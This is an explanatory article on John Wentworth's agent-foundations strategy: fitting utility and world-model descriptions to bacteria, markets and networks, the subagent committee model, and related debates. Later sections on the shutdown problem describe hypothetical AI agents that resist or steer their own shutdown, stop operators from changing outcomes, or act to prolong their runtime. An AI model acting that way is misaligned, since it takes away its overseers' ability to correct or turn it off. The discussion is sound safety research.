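# John Wentworth's "Characterizing Real-World Agents" Strategy for a Theory of Agency

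## The 2019 proposal to study existing agents first

On 8 October 2019, John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, proposed on the forum LessWrong that work on a mathematical theory of agents should begin with the study of existing ones. AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence pursue the goals people intend for it. An agent, in this literature, is a system that pursues consistent goals across varied circumstances. Between clear agents such as humans and clear non-agents such as rocks are systems that behave somewhat like agents some of the time, such as bacteria, thermostats, neural networks and financial markets. Wentworth suggested taking the best available mathematical description of agents, trying to fit it to one of these systems, and revising the mathematics wherever it did not fit.

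The proposal belongs to agent foundations, which seeks a mathematical account of what agents are and how they reason. Matt MacDermott's *Some Summaries of Agent Foundations Work* (2023) gives a common motive for this research: most accounts of how AI could go badly wrong involve a powerful agent with a goal nobody wanted it to have, so a mathematical model of agency ought to help people understand the danger and deal with it.

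### World-models, utility functions and coherence

The standard description of an agent consists of a world-model and a utility function. The world-model is the set of beliefs about the environment that the agent's internal workings encode, usually represented as probabilities. The utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent updates its probabilities as evidence comes in and picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given that action.

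A commuter thinks there is a 30% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 8 in any weather, while going without has a utility of 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Going without therefore has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is less than 8, so the commuter takes the umbrella. A second commuter thinks the chance of rain is only 10% but rates getting wet at −20 instead of 0. Going without then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, so this commuter takes the umbrella too. An onlooker sees both make the same choice, even though their beliefs and preferences differ.

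The usual argument for expecting real systems to fit this description rests on coherence theorems, which show that, given certain assumptions, a system either acts as if it maximizes a utility function or can be made to lose resources. Richard Ngo (2019) gives a familiar example in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*. A traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller ends up back at the start, $150 poorer, with the same reasons to set off again. No utility function over the three cities fits these choices, because San Jose would have to score higher than San Francisco, Berkeley higher than San Jose, and San Francisco higher than Berkeley.

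The best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, rests on four conditions. Completeness means that for any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out cycles like the traveller's. Continuity means, roughly, that a small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed. Independence means that mixing the same third prospect into both options does not reverse a preference. Any agent that meets all four conditions behaves as though it were maximizing expected utility.

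Katja Grace (2021) described three ways coherence arguments could bear on actual creatures and machines: an agent may have reason to reform its own incoherent preferences, the designers or selection processes that produce agents may favour coherent ones, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. The second and third are the relevant ones for Wentworth's examples, since evolution shaped bacteria, training shaped neural networks and competition between traders shapes markets.

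Wentworth thought the standard description captured much about agency but was at best incomplete for alignment. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, discusses one well-known gap. Every actual agent is a small part of the world it is trying to model. The paper contrasts this with AIXI, an idealized agent that stands outside its environment, interacts with it only through fixed channels, and has to be larger than the world it reasons about.

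### Designing an ideal agent or describing existing ones

A few weeks before the October post, Wentworth argued in *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?* that researchers want a theory of agency for two different purposes. Some want to design an artificial agent that performs well almost anywhere and keeps its goals while it modifies itself. Others want an AI to understand humans as agents, which requires explaining how things made of atoms can want anything and reliably working out what they want from physical measurements.

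The two purposes call for different kinds of theorem. A designer needs an existence proof, which shows that at least one design has some desirable properties. Someone describing existing agents needs a characterization, which shows that any system with certain properties must have a particular structure. The designer therefore wants the strongest properties available, even if most agents lack them. Weak properties are enough for describing existing agents, as long as they are realistic and apply to a wide range of agents.

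Wentworth used logical induction as an example of a result that helps with designing agents but hardly helps with understanding existing ones. It is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, and it guarantees that a reasoner with finite resources eventually reaches sensible beliefs about them. Wentworth considered it a major step for design, but bacteria and cats probably do not contain logical inductors, and humans probably do not either, though he thought that more debatable. Among open problems, he classed how an agent can hand its goals on to a successor as mainly a design question, and whether agent-like behaviour requires an agent-like internal architecture as mainly a question about existing agents. He thought both lines of work were necessary, and his impression was that most researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit most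 associated with agent foundations, were thinking about design.

MacDermott later named these the normative and descriptive branches in *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* (2023). The most ambitious hope of the normative branch had been to understand ideal agency well enough to build a safe AI by hand from the theory, and MacDermott judged that this hope had faded as mainstream machine learning advanced quickly. The most ambitious aim of the descriptive branch is to take the weights of a neural network, or a cellular model of a squirrel, and identify what goals and world-model the system has, if any. This gives the descriptive branch an advantage, because such a method would apply to an AI that nobody had designed from theory.

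Describing agents in general might also be much harder than building one. A commenter pointed MacDermott to a paper arguing that a builder has to understand only one agent, whereas a general descriptive theory has to cover them all. MacDermott replied that the tasks call for different kinds of understanding. In MacDermott's example, writing a perfect chess program is a different job from summarizing how an arbitrary program plays, which someone could attempt without knowing the rules. That is a fair answer to the charge that one task contains the other, but it doesn't settle which is more feasible.

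Daniel Filan put a sharper version of the worry to Wentworth in episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022). He suggested that the AI systems that matter most may end up closer to an ideal agent than to the gut bacterium *E. coli*, and asked why not study the ideal directly. Wentworth answered that an ideal agent is a limiting case which real agents approach to different degrees, humans more closely than bacteria and bacteria more closely than rocks. He argued that people don't find the right mathematics for a limiting case by searching blindly through possible theorems, and that they need to get the concepts from studying real agents. By 2022 he was recommending the study of existing agents as the way to discover what an ideal agent is, which goes further than the division of labour he had drawn in 2019.

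The research note *Ideal agent* supports the opposite order. It suggests defining agents by contrast with an idealized version, on the grounds that ideal behaviour, such as attaining maximum expected utility, is relatively easy to define. Wentworth disputes that it is so easy, and his main evidence comes from financial markets.

### The procedure

The researcher starts with a characterization of agents, which need not be a good one. It can be the standard one, in which any inexploitable system (one that no series of trades can leave with strictly less) has a world-model and a utility function. The researcher then picks a real system that appears inexploitable and tries to extract a world-model and a utility function from it.

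A successful extraction condenses a mass of detail into a compact account. *E. coli* has about 4,400 genes, and as Wentworth said on AXRP, a computer can simulate a dynamical system of that size without giving anyone an intuition for what the cell is doing. Biologists get that intuition by thinking of the cell as an agent. A successful extraction would give it a mathematical basis.

If the theory fails to fit a real system, the system may not behave much like an agent in the circumstances under study, in which case the failure does not count against the theory. Alternatively, the system may behave like an agent and the characterization may be too narrow. The researcher then looks for the assumption that the system violates and generalizes the theory so that it no longer needs that assumption. Telling the two cases apart requires a standard of agent-like behaviour that does not depend on the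 theory being tested. Otherwise, a researcher could dismiss every misfit by saying that the system is not much of an agent.

Wentworth had such a standard for markets, because he was confident that nobody can extract free money from one, except perhaps in very small amounts over very short times. When he found that markets in general have no utility function, he still considered them agent-like and changed the theory, replacing the single maximizer with a committee of several.

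Wentworth required that the repaired theory still be a characterization. Prospect theory, the psychologists' account of how people weigh gains against losses and misjudge probabilities, predicts human choices well, but he set it aside because nothing suggests that every effective pursuer of goals would share those habits. He wanted results like the coherence theorems, which give fairly general conditions under which updating on evidence and maximizing expected utility is the best strategy, and so apply to any system that meets those conditions. This requirement keeps researchers from making a separate patch for each organism. It also makes the work much harder, because they must return to the general theory if even one bacterium doesn't fit it.

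An earlier post by Wentworth, *Embedded Agency: Not Just an AI Problem*, from June 2019, contains the questions that such projects would try to answer. Biologists already describe *E. coli* as gathering information and making decisions that roughly maximize its fitness in the environment where it evolved. Wentworth asked which equations they would solve to recover the cell's beliefs and utility function if they had a complete physical model of it, down to every reaction rate and molecular motor. A professor of computational biology he had worked with remarked that this question was more or less the entire problem of biology.

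For markets, Wentworth assumed only plentiful data on prices and transactions. The task is to infer the model of the economy those prices imply and what each participant wants, expressed as a utility function. For a trained neural network, an engineer can read every parameter and governing equation but still has no method for decoding the categories into which the network divides the world. Wentworth also included the human brain, supposing a full map of its connections. For the bacterium, the network and the brain, he instead assumed complete knowledge of the parts, so the remaining task was to translate that knowledge into beliefs and wants.

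### Ngo's objection: what does "approximates" mean?

The June post relied on the claim that bacteria, brains and networks "approximate" ideal reasoning. Ngo objected in the comments that using the word so loosely was deeply misleading. He mentioned the "blue-minimising robot", a stock example of a machine that fires a laser at anything blue in view but has no plan to rid the world of blue. Describing it as maximizing a utility function credits it with a goal it does not have. He also thought no one should describe a single neuron's processing as Bayesian reasoning, even approximately.

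The comment drew on an essay from that February, in which Ngo asked what it would take for observed behaviour to be incoherent. If utility is assigned to whole histories of the world, no behaviour is incoherent, because a traveller who circles the Bay Area may simply value histories that contain circular journeys. If utility is assigned only to the state of the world at a given moment, the circling does look incoherent, but so do some sensible goals. For example, someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and no single moment contains enough information to show whether that has happened. The traveller also never returns to exactly the same state, having aged and formed new memories. Ngo concluded that formal coherence is a poor predictor of real behaviour. He later lost confidence in his two definitions but stood by the broad argument.

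The first of Wentworth's two replies was that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a bad place to start, because it takes probabilities as given without specifying what in the physical system corresponds to them. He preferred arguments from finance and betting, which assume only that the system can't be exploited and show that it maximizes utility under at least one set of probabilities. This approach shifts the emphasis to finding the system's world-model.

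Wentworth's second reply matters more for the strategy. Ngo's argument considers only the agent's behaviour, whereas Wentworth proposed to study its internal mechanism. A researcher who knows the mechanism can work out what the system would have done in situations that never arose, and can check whether the traveller's brain computes anything that places a value on circular journeys. Wentworth distinguished his project in the same way from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a goal from behaviour alone.

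This refutes the claim that no evidence could ever settle the matter, but it does not define "approximates". Someone who has traced every reaction in a bacterium must still decide how far the chemistry can depart from Bayes' rule before the comparison fails. Checking the traveller's brain requires a way to recognize which part of it represents going in circles. Whether any fact determines this is also disputed, and Wentworth's attempt to settle that dispute became his work on natural abstractions.

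### The reasons for the strategy

Wentworth's first reason was that theorists who work only with symbols lose their sense of direction, and that studying real systems restores it. Alex Altair (2025) takes nearly the opposite view in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*. He is concerned with very powerful agents, which did not exist when he wrote, and he did not think the AI models of the day qualified. He compares his work to computability theory, which Alan Turing developed in 1936 without, as far as Altair can tell, running experiments to resolve his difficulties. In his view, people lack understanding of information they already have. A commenter objected at length that humans and current AI models are both available to study, and asked why anyone should trust a theory of agency that applies to neither.

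Wentworth learned that markets lack a utility function by coming across an existing economics theorem about ideal markets, not by measuring a market. Looking at a real kind of system showed him where to search, as he had said it would, but the correction came from mathematics of the sort that Altair does.

The second reason was that the work makes progress either way, by explaining a real system if it succeeds or by exposing a gap in the theory, with an example, if it fails. This is persuasive as long as the attempt clearly succeeds or fails. It may do neither if nobody knows which equations to solve, and the professor's remark about biology suggests that such projects often end this way. Success can also teach nothing about the system, if every possible behaviour fits some utility function over histories. The researcher then has to look for something more specific, such as a utility function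 that corresponds to identifiable machinery inside the cell.

Third, Wentworth argued that the work bears directly on alignment, because the part of the problem that concerns human values basically amounts to characterizing what humans want and the categories in which they think. Characterizing what *E. coli* wants would be a natural stepping stone. The *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, a survey of the field from the following January, states that learning values from human behaviour requires separating the influence of values from that of beliefs and planning, and that there is no clear way to do this. The two commuters with their umbrellas are a simple example of this problem. Evidence about internal mechanism could help decide between explanations that fit the same behaviour, which makes this the strongest of his reasons, though it supports studying brains more directly than studying bacteria.

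His last reason was that few researchers combine mathematics with the biology, economics, machine learning or neuroscience that the strategy also calls for. He was willing to bet that those who did could still make large discoveries. A survey by Jonas Hallgren (2026) shows how much material is available by tracing separate mathematical traditions for modelling agents in robotics, cybernetics, cognitive science, economics and biology. The market result fits this reason best, since economists already had the theorem Wentworth needed.

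### What existing agents lack

Wentworth himself raised the objection that the systems around us lack abilities that could be crucial in an advanced AI, especially reflection (reasoning about oneself) and planned self-modification. A theory drawn only from them would probably be incomplete. He answered that nobody works out general relativity before Newtonian gravity. General relativity has to reproduce Newtonian gravity at low speeds and low energies, and a theory of self-modifying agents should likewise reduce to the simpler theory for agents that do not modify themselves. His committee description is a small example, since it reduces to an ordinary utility function when a system has no internal state.

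The analogy with Newtonian physics supports the claim that a simple theory can survive inside a better one, but it is weaker evidence that this will happen with agency. Newton's theory predicted the motions of the planets so precisely for two centuries that the small anomaly in Mercury's orbit was informative. No description of a bacterium as an agent is nearly that precise. Speed and energy also vary smoothly, so physicists can say how far the old theory remains accurate. It is not obvious that reflection comes in degrees in the same way.

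Two years later, Garrabrant raised a related point, suggesting that reflection might be a central part of agency and that MIRI's work was aimed at the narrower class of agents that have it. Wentworth agreed that reflection would matter a great deal once AI systems began to improve themselves, but he expected it to be far easier to analyse after the non-reflective foundations were in place. He thought people could understand the agency of *E. coli* without fully understanding that of humans, but not the reverse. Garrabrant accepted this and endorsed the research programme.

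A deeper doubt is whether agency follows simple general laws, as motion does. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki entry on the debate, Richard Ngo coined the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for the view that intelligence is more like momentum, which physicists capture in a short equation, than like evolutionary fitness, which depends on many details of organism and environment. Ngo criticized that view at the time but has since moved a long way towards it. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he now holds that the principles of agency are the same at every scale, so evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment.

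## Whether a financial market has a utility function

Wentworth ran the whole procedure on one kind of system, financial markets. He began by asking what utility function the world's markets maximize. A loose reading of the coherence theorems suggests that there must be one, because markets are nearly inexploitable. He was looking for what economists call a representative agent, a single utility maximizer whose choices would match those of the whole market. Economists had already found that in general no such agent exists.

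### Wealth as hidden state

How a market responds to an offer depends on who owns what, which prices don't show. As traders trade, some grow richer than others, and the market's combined holdings shift towards what the richer ones want, even if every price ends up where it started. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth described the distribution of wealth as hidden state, meaning internal variables that can change in response to the system's own choices.

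Nate Soares of MIRI later gave an example with two traders, Alice and Bob, who own peppers (p) and mushrooms (m). Alice's utility is log10(p) + log100(m), and Bob's is log100(p) + log10(m). A number's base-100 logarithm is half its base-10 logarithm, so doubling her peppers is worth twice as much to Alice as doubling her mushrooms, and the reverse holds for Bob. An outsider offers the market 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms.

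Suppose Alice has 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, Bob has 6 peppers and 1 mushroom, and the market is offered 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. Only Alice can supply the mushrooms, so the decision is hers. Her utility would rise from log10(30,000) + log100(20,000) ≈ 4.48 + 2.15 = 6.63 to log10(55,000) + log100(10,000) ≈ 4.74 + 2.00 = 6.74, so the market accepts. Now suppose Bob has 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, while Alice has 3 peppers and 2 mushrooms. The same trade would lower Bob's utility from log100(120,000) + log10(20,000) ≈ 2.54 + 4.30 = 6.84 to log100(145,000) + log10(10,000) ≈ 2.58 + 4.00 = 6.58, so the market refuses.

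Soares intended both markets to have the same price, 3 peppers per mushroom, so that an outsider who saw only the price could not predict the answer. But he differentiated the logarithms incorrectly and got the traders' holdings the wrong way round. With the holdings above, an extra mushroom is worth 0.75 peppers to Alice and 12 to Bob, so the two markets would have very different prices. At a price of 3, Alice would hold 6 peppers for every mushroom, and Bob would hold 1.5.

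The conclusion still holds after the correction if the offer is 60,000 peppers in exchange for 10,000 mushrooms. A rich Alice with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms accepts, because her utility rises from 7.23 to 7.26. A rich Bob with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms refuses, because his utility would fall from 6.54 to 6.48. The price is 3 in both markets. The example still assumes that the two markets start with different distributions of wealth. Wentworth told Soares that the economics literature also covers cases that don't depend on that difference, but Soares had not constructed one.

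### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth traced the failure to the completeness condition. He illustrated incomplete preferences with someone who prefers either pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and likes a pizza with both toppings best. This person won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, whereas an indifferent person would trade in either direction if it were free. The first person's preferences contain no exploitable cycle, but no utility function over pizzas describes them.

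A committee of two can describe these preferences if each member can veto any change. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. The first vetoes a swap from pepperoni to mushrooms, the second vetoes the reverse, and neither objects to adding the other topping to a pizza that has only one.

To generalize this, Wentworth gave each option one coordinate per committee member. Cheese is (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1) and both toppings (1, 1). The committee prefers one pizza to another when the first scores at least as high on both coordinates and higher on at least one. The order dimension of a set of preferences is the smallest number of coordinates that reproduces them, and so the number of members the committee needs. It is 2 in the pizza example. For any finite set of options, preferences without cycles have a finite order dimension,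 so some committee can represent them. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members.

The same device handles preferences that depend on history. Wentworth imagined a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. He split New York into two states, one for each route. The traveller cannot move directly between these states and so has no preference between them. Likewise, traders never spontaneously vote to redistribute their wealth, so a market has no preference between two distributions of wealth. It accepts an outside offer if the traders can share the proceeds so that none loses.

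Wentworth proposed using committees of this kind almost anywhere that people had used a single utility function, because he thought the pressures that make systems inexploitable usually don't penalize dependence on history. He applied the idea to people too, betting that an AI that could one day read a person's values from a complete map of the brain would find something closer to several negotiating optimizers than to one. He had not worked out how to include uncertainty, and left that as an open conjecture.

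### Soares's counterargument

Soares challenged this in a conversation after a public debate between Wentworth and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and published a stylized version of the conversation in 2023. Soares and Wentworth agreed that being inexploitable is a weaker property than never passing up a guaranteed gain. For example, a system might refuse to trade 1 mushroom for 1 pepper, and also refuse to trade 1 pepper for 2 mushrooms. Nobody can exploit it, but it would have gained a mushroom by accepting both trades. A system needs the stronger property to have a utility function. Wentworth thought competition enforced only the weaker one, while Soares expected a market of sufficiently competent traders to have both.

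Their disagreement centered on two offers. In the first, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, so a committee with vetoes accepts neither. Soares replied that capable traders would accept both, leaving Alice with 2 more peppers and Bob with what he had before, and that Alice would then give Bob 1 pepper, so each would gain 1 overall.

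This requires side deals at prices other than the market's, and Soares expected traders to fight for the chance to make them. He thought they could sometimes do it even without side payments. Suppose Alice and Bob know that a fair coin will decide between two offers, one that gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and one that does the reverse. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever comes, each gains about $500,000 on average. Soares granted that utility functions alone do not determine how to divide such gains, and that the traders also need some shared idea of what is fair.

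### The pizza contract

Wentworth and David Lorell withdrew the 2019 claim in *Why Not Subagents?* (June 2023). Wentworth wrote that Soares had convinced him it was wrong, because a system with incomplete preferences can do better by its own standards if it commits to more complete ones. Neither Wentworth nor Soares had developed the argument at first. Wentworth returned to it because the philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed, in a contest entry, using incomplete preferences to solve the shutdown problem, which is how to design a capable AI that will let people turn it off.

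The new example has two people, John and David, share a pizza. Both like cheese least and sausage best. In between, John ranks pepperoni above mushroom above anchovy, while David ranks anchovy above pepperoni above mushroom. They get a few chances to swap their current pizza for a randomly chosen one, and either can veto a swap. If they have mushroom, John vetoes anchovy. If they have anchovy, David vetoes pepperoni. These vetoes block the route from mushroom through anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

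Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on switching from mushroom to anchovy and David gives up his veto on switching from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair would then rank every topping, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. But if offers to switch from anchovy to pepperoni are much more common than offers to switch from mushroom to anchovy, David would lose more anchovy pizza than he gains and have no reason to sign.

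Wentworth and Lorell solved this by randomizing. At the signing, a random draw decides whether each veto lapses, with probabilities chosen to keep the overall chance of anchovy the same. Suppose John's concession would raise that chance by 10 percentage points and David's would lower it by 20. Ignoring any interaction between the two, John should concede for certain and David with probability one half. The draw then only shifts some probability from mushroom to pepperoni, a change both men want. Suitable probabilities always exist, because the chance of anchovy rises continuously with the probability of John's concession and falls continuously with that of David's.

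The general argument concerns three options A, B and C such that the system prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Wentworth and Lorell argued that whenever three such options exist, a randomized contract of this kind makes the system better off. If none exist, a utility function already describes the system's preferences. Incomplete preferences are therefore unstable, and a system that keeps improving its contracts ends up as a utility maximizer unless bargaining breaks down.

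They presented this as an intuitive argument that still needed a rigorous version, and listed several gaps. John and David must expect the same offers, or they may not find probabilities that suit them both. The two also think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. For example, if many vegetarians are offering sausage pizza for mushroom, a mushroom pizza is worth holding even if neither of them wants to eat it. A better version of the argument would have to allow for that.

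Wentworth and Lorell challenged economists to explain why, if markets have no representative agent, nobody is getting rich by arranging the missing contracts and taking a share of the gains. One commenter answered that contracts can cost more than they are worth. The commenter also cited the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that when a buyer and a seller each have private information about what a good is worth to them, no arrangement can in general secure every beneficial trade without an outside subsidy. Contracts that reveal such information only under agreed conditions might help, but the commenter expected these to be expensive too.

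This is a good reason to think existing markets still lack a utility function. The 2023 argument shows what traders would gain by completing the market's preferences, but it assumes they can write and enforce the contracts at no cost. The committee therefore remains a reasonable description of actual markets. When it vetoes a change, the traders miss gains that are still too expensive to collect through contracts.

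### Whether foresight makes the contract unnecessary

Thornley objected that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only one rule for acting on incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. He proposed the Caprice Rule, under which an agent never follows a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by every one of its utility functions and better by at least one. It may choose arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. If John and David follow this rule and know that both offers are coming, they accept anchovy to get pepperoni later, and they need no contract. If they cannot foresee the offers, they don't know that accepting anchovy would lead to pepperoni, so they have no reason to sign one.

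Wentworth answered that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which offers will arrive. Thornley extended his rule to cover this by treating the swap to anchovy as a lottery that may or may not lead to pepperoni. An agent that prefers the lottery to mushroom takes the lottery, and if it has no preference, neither choice is a mistake. Another commenter disagreed, because always accepting the lottery leads to something better than mushroom in some cases and to something incomparable with mushroom in the rest. Thornley replied that a rule requiring agents to prefer such lotteries would produce cyclic preferences. He also gave the example of someone choosing between an accounting career and a gamble that will probably lead to a music career, with a small chance of the accounting career plus an extra dollar in salary. That person can reasonably have no preference, despite the extra dollar.

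In his reply, Thornley argued against the claim that a far-sighted agent must complete its own preferences. He left open another case that Wentworth and Lorell had raised, in which a designer, evolution or a training process shapes an agent that does not look ahead. Thornley called their result for that case interesting in its own right, but pointed out that human designers could choose to leave the agent's preferences incomplete. Nobody makes that choice for a bacterium, so the 2023 argument still largely holds for the systems Wentworth wanted to study. Thornley also acknowledged, as a weakness in his own proposal, that an agent with gaps in its preferences has no obvious reason to keep them, since filling one in never leads to a choice that it currently disprefers.

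Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formalised the defence. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and chooses any that was not strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point. He proved that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, even under uncertainty. He also argued informally that repeated choices would not gradually complete the preferences of an agent that can foresee the possible choices ahead. For an agent that discovers new choices along the way, he proved that the choice between some options remains arbitrary, however many choices the agent faces.

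Wentworth replied that this moves the completion of the agent's preferences to the start, because the agent picks a plan arbitrarily and then acts as though its preferences were complete. If the off switch gets pressed under one acceptable plan but not under another, the agent might commit to either and then stop its operators from changing the outcome. Petersen answered that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions to prevent this, though he had not yet analysed an agent that met them all. Wentworth saw the crux as whether the gap in the agent's preferences would still show in its behaviour, so that it would never spend resources to get the switch pressed or left alone.

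### Incomplete preferences in 2025 and 2026

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley continues to build on incomplete preferences, proposing to train AI agents to have preferences only between possible lives of the same length. Such an agent might prefer making more money for its user by a given date, but it has no preference between any life that ends on Monday and any life that ends on Friday, however well either goes. Thornley defines a lack of preference as choosing at random, whereas Wentworth's committee keeps what it has when it lacks a preference. Thornley favors his definition partly because some choices have no obvious status quo.

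An agent that chose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it would not be very safe. Thornley avoids this problem by arguing that a competent agent never gives any lifespan a probability of exactly zero, so it faces some chance of every lifespan whatever it does. He then shows that, under conditions he expects competent agents to meet, the agent will not give up anything to make one lifespan more likely than another. It behaves like an expected utility maximizer that is certain it cannot affect when it will be shut down. He also notes that the agent's preferences are complete in deployment, and he has dropped the proposal's old name, the Incomplete Preferences Proposal. The agent can avoid exploitation by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but an engineer only needs the agent to be able to do it.

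*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also gives incomplete preferences a role in AI safety, and models the shutdown problem as a game in which an AI tries to satisfy human preferences. Thorstad (2026) is more critical in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to be neutral about how long an episode lasts while collecting coins efficiently in the time they have. The agents came close to the maximum on both measures. But in Thorstad's example, an agent can press a button that lets it run for five steps instead of two and collect more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, while a neutral one presses it only some of the time, and the number of coins it forgoes can be made arbitrarily large.

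The neutral agent has the market's failing by design. It passes up gains that a single maximizer of coins would take, and its designers accept the loss because they want to avoid an agent that will do anything to prolong its life. Thorstad doubts that this danger is well enough established to justify the loss.

### Whether weak optimizers matter for alignment

Soares agreed that many existing optimizers are even worse at taking guaranteed gains than at avoiding exploitation, but he did not think this mattered much for alignment, because an AI powerful enough to be decisive would not leave valuable resources unclaimed. Wentworth replied that the pancreas and the thalamus will not start trading the body's energy supply between themselves. Soares agreed, and said this was connected to the fact that pancreases, unlike AI, do not threaten human survival.

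Wentworth still expected to learn things from bacteria and markets that would apply to humans and AI. For working out human values in particular, he bet that inexploitability describes most people better than full agency does.

In comments on the published dialogue, he said that Soares's argument had changed his views considerably and was correct at least for markets of fairly intelligent agents, though he remained unsure how far it applied to weaker agents. He also now understood why Soares cared mostly about highly intelligent agents. He thought the crux was whether alignment should aim for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction from people, and he had moved substantially towards Soares's view on that question.

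Wentworth's main remaining disagreement was about how an intelligence made of weak subagents would develop. The whole system might become more capable without its parts becoming clever enough to make the deals Soares described. If human values resemble a market of weak subagents, Wentworth was not convinced that making each subagent a shrewd negotiator would be the right way to extend his own values.

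## What selection implies about an agent's internal structure

In *Selection Theorems* (September 2021), Wentworth proposed a way to keep a repaired theory of agency general. Evolution, neural network training and economic competition all keep what does well and discard what does badly. A selection theorem describes the internal structure that such a process favours across a broad class of environments. Researchers using this approach ask what kinds of goals and beliefs these processes tend to produce, rather than what one bacterium wants.

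Wentworth listed his 2019 procedure as one way to find selection theorems. Another was to start from an observation. For example, animals that stay in one place don't usually evolve brains, and he asked whether this could become a general theorem about agents. He expected a few fundamental theorems to eventually unify the results, and he thought good enough ones would go most of the way towards solving the hardest parts of alignment.

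Wentworth called this structure an agent's type signature. In programming, a type signature states what kind of input a function takes and what kind of output it returns. For an agent, it covers what kinds of mathematical object represent its goals and world-model, what inputs and outputs each has, and how these relate to the cells or transistors that make up the system. For example, a utility function might rank the outcomes of bets, momentary states of the world or whole histories. Wentworth thought human goals are about things in people's own world-models, which no one can bet on directly.

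Charlie Steiner asked in the comments what stops Wentworth from modelling people as having probabilistic beliefs for one purpose and lists of propositions for another. Wentworth replied that the system being modelled limits the choice of model. If a forecast has two separate peaks, a single best estimate with a margin of error will mislead people, even if they find that format convenient.

### Coherence theorems and the missing step

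A coherence theorem gives a type signature in which the utility function and the probabilities are both defined over the outcomes of bets. It establishes little about how these relate to the physical system. The agent affects its environment only through the bets, and only its choices have to fit the utility function and probabilities, so nothing inside the agent has to correspond to either.

The theorem shows that for any strategy that doesn't fit the description, some other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. It doesn't cover selection either, so to conclude that evolution or training will produce a strategy that fits, one must also assume that the better strategy is available and that the process can find it. Wentworth acknowledged both assumptions.

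The Kelly criterion, a result about repeated betting, is more directly about selection. Suppose traders can repeatedly bet at even odds on an event with a 60% chance. A trader who stakes 20% of their wealth each time gains about 2% per bet in the long run. One who stakes half loses about 3% per bet, and one who stakes everything, which maximizes expected wealth, almost certainly goes broke. The 20% stake maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, and traders who follow that rule have the highest long-run growth rate with probability 1. Wentworth noted that a market of such traders is equivalent to a single expected utility maximizer, unlike markets in general.

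### The Gooder Regulator Theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that controls something else, as a thermostat controls a room's temperature, and they defined successful regulation as making the outcome as predictable as possible. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth pointed out that they had proved much less than they claimed in the title. They assumed that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, and showed that the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in a given state. A regulator that merely copies its input would count as a model. A commenter added that, under their definition of success, a regulator could succeed by doing nothing and leaving a city's streets reliably full of garbage.

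Wentworth's repaired version, known as the Gooder Regulator Theorem, makes the regulator remember something. Imagine a commuter who hears a weather forecast X in the evening and learns in the morning how far she has to walk, Y. She then decides whether to take an umbrella. Overnight she keeps only a memory M of the forecast. The theorem assumes that her decisions are optimal and that M holds as little information as optimal decisions allow. It also assumes that whenever two forecasts imply different probabilities for the weather S, the best decision differs for at least one possible walk. It follows that two forecasts leave her with the same memory exactly when they imply the same probabilities:

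M(X) = M(X′) if and only if P(S | X) = P(S | X′).

If two forecasts both imply a 30% chance of rain, the same decisions are best for every walk, so the walker would store needless information by remembering which forecast she saw. If one implies 30% and the other 35%, there is some walk for which the umbrella is worth taking at 35% but not at 30%. She has to remember the difference because she doesn't yet know which walk she will face. Wentworth concluded that M stores the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities of the possible states given the evidence.

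The theorem determines only which forecasts share a memory. The commuter could remember a different colour for each probability and still satisfy it. As another commenter noted, an observer can't recover the probabilities from the memories alone and also has to know how she acts on them. The theorem also doesn't show that she has a separate goal or plans ahead. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) makes a stronger criticism of Conant and Ashby's original theorem and of a simpler repair by Wentworth, pointing out that those results imply nothing about internal structure.

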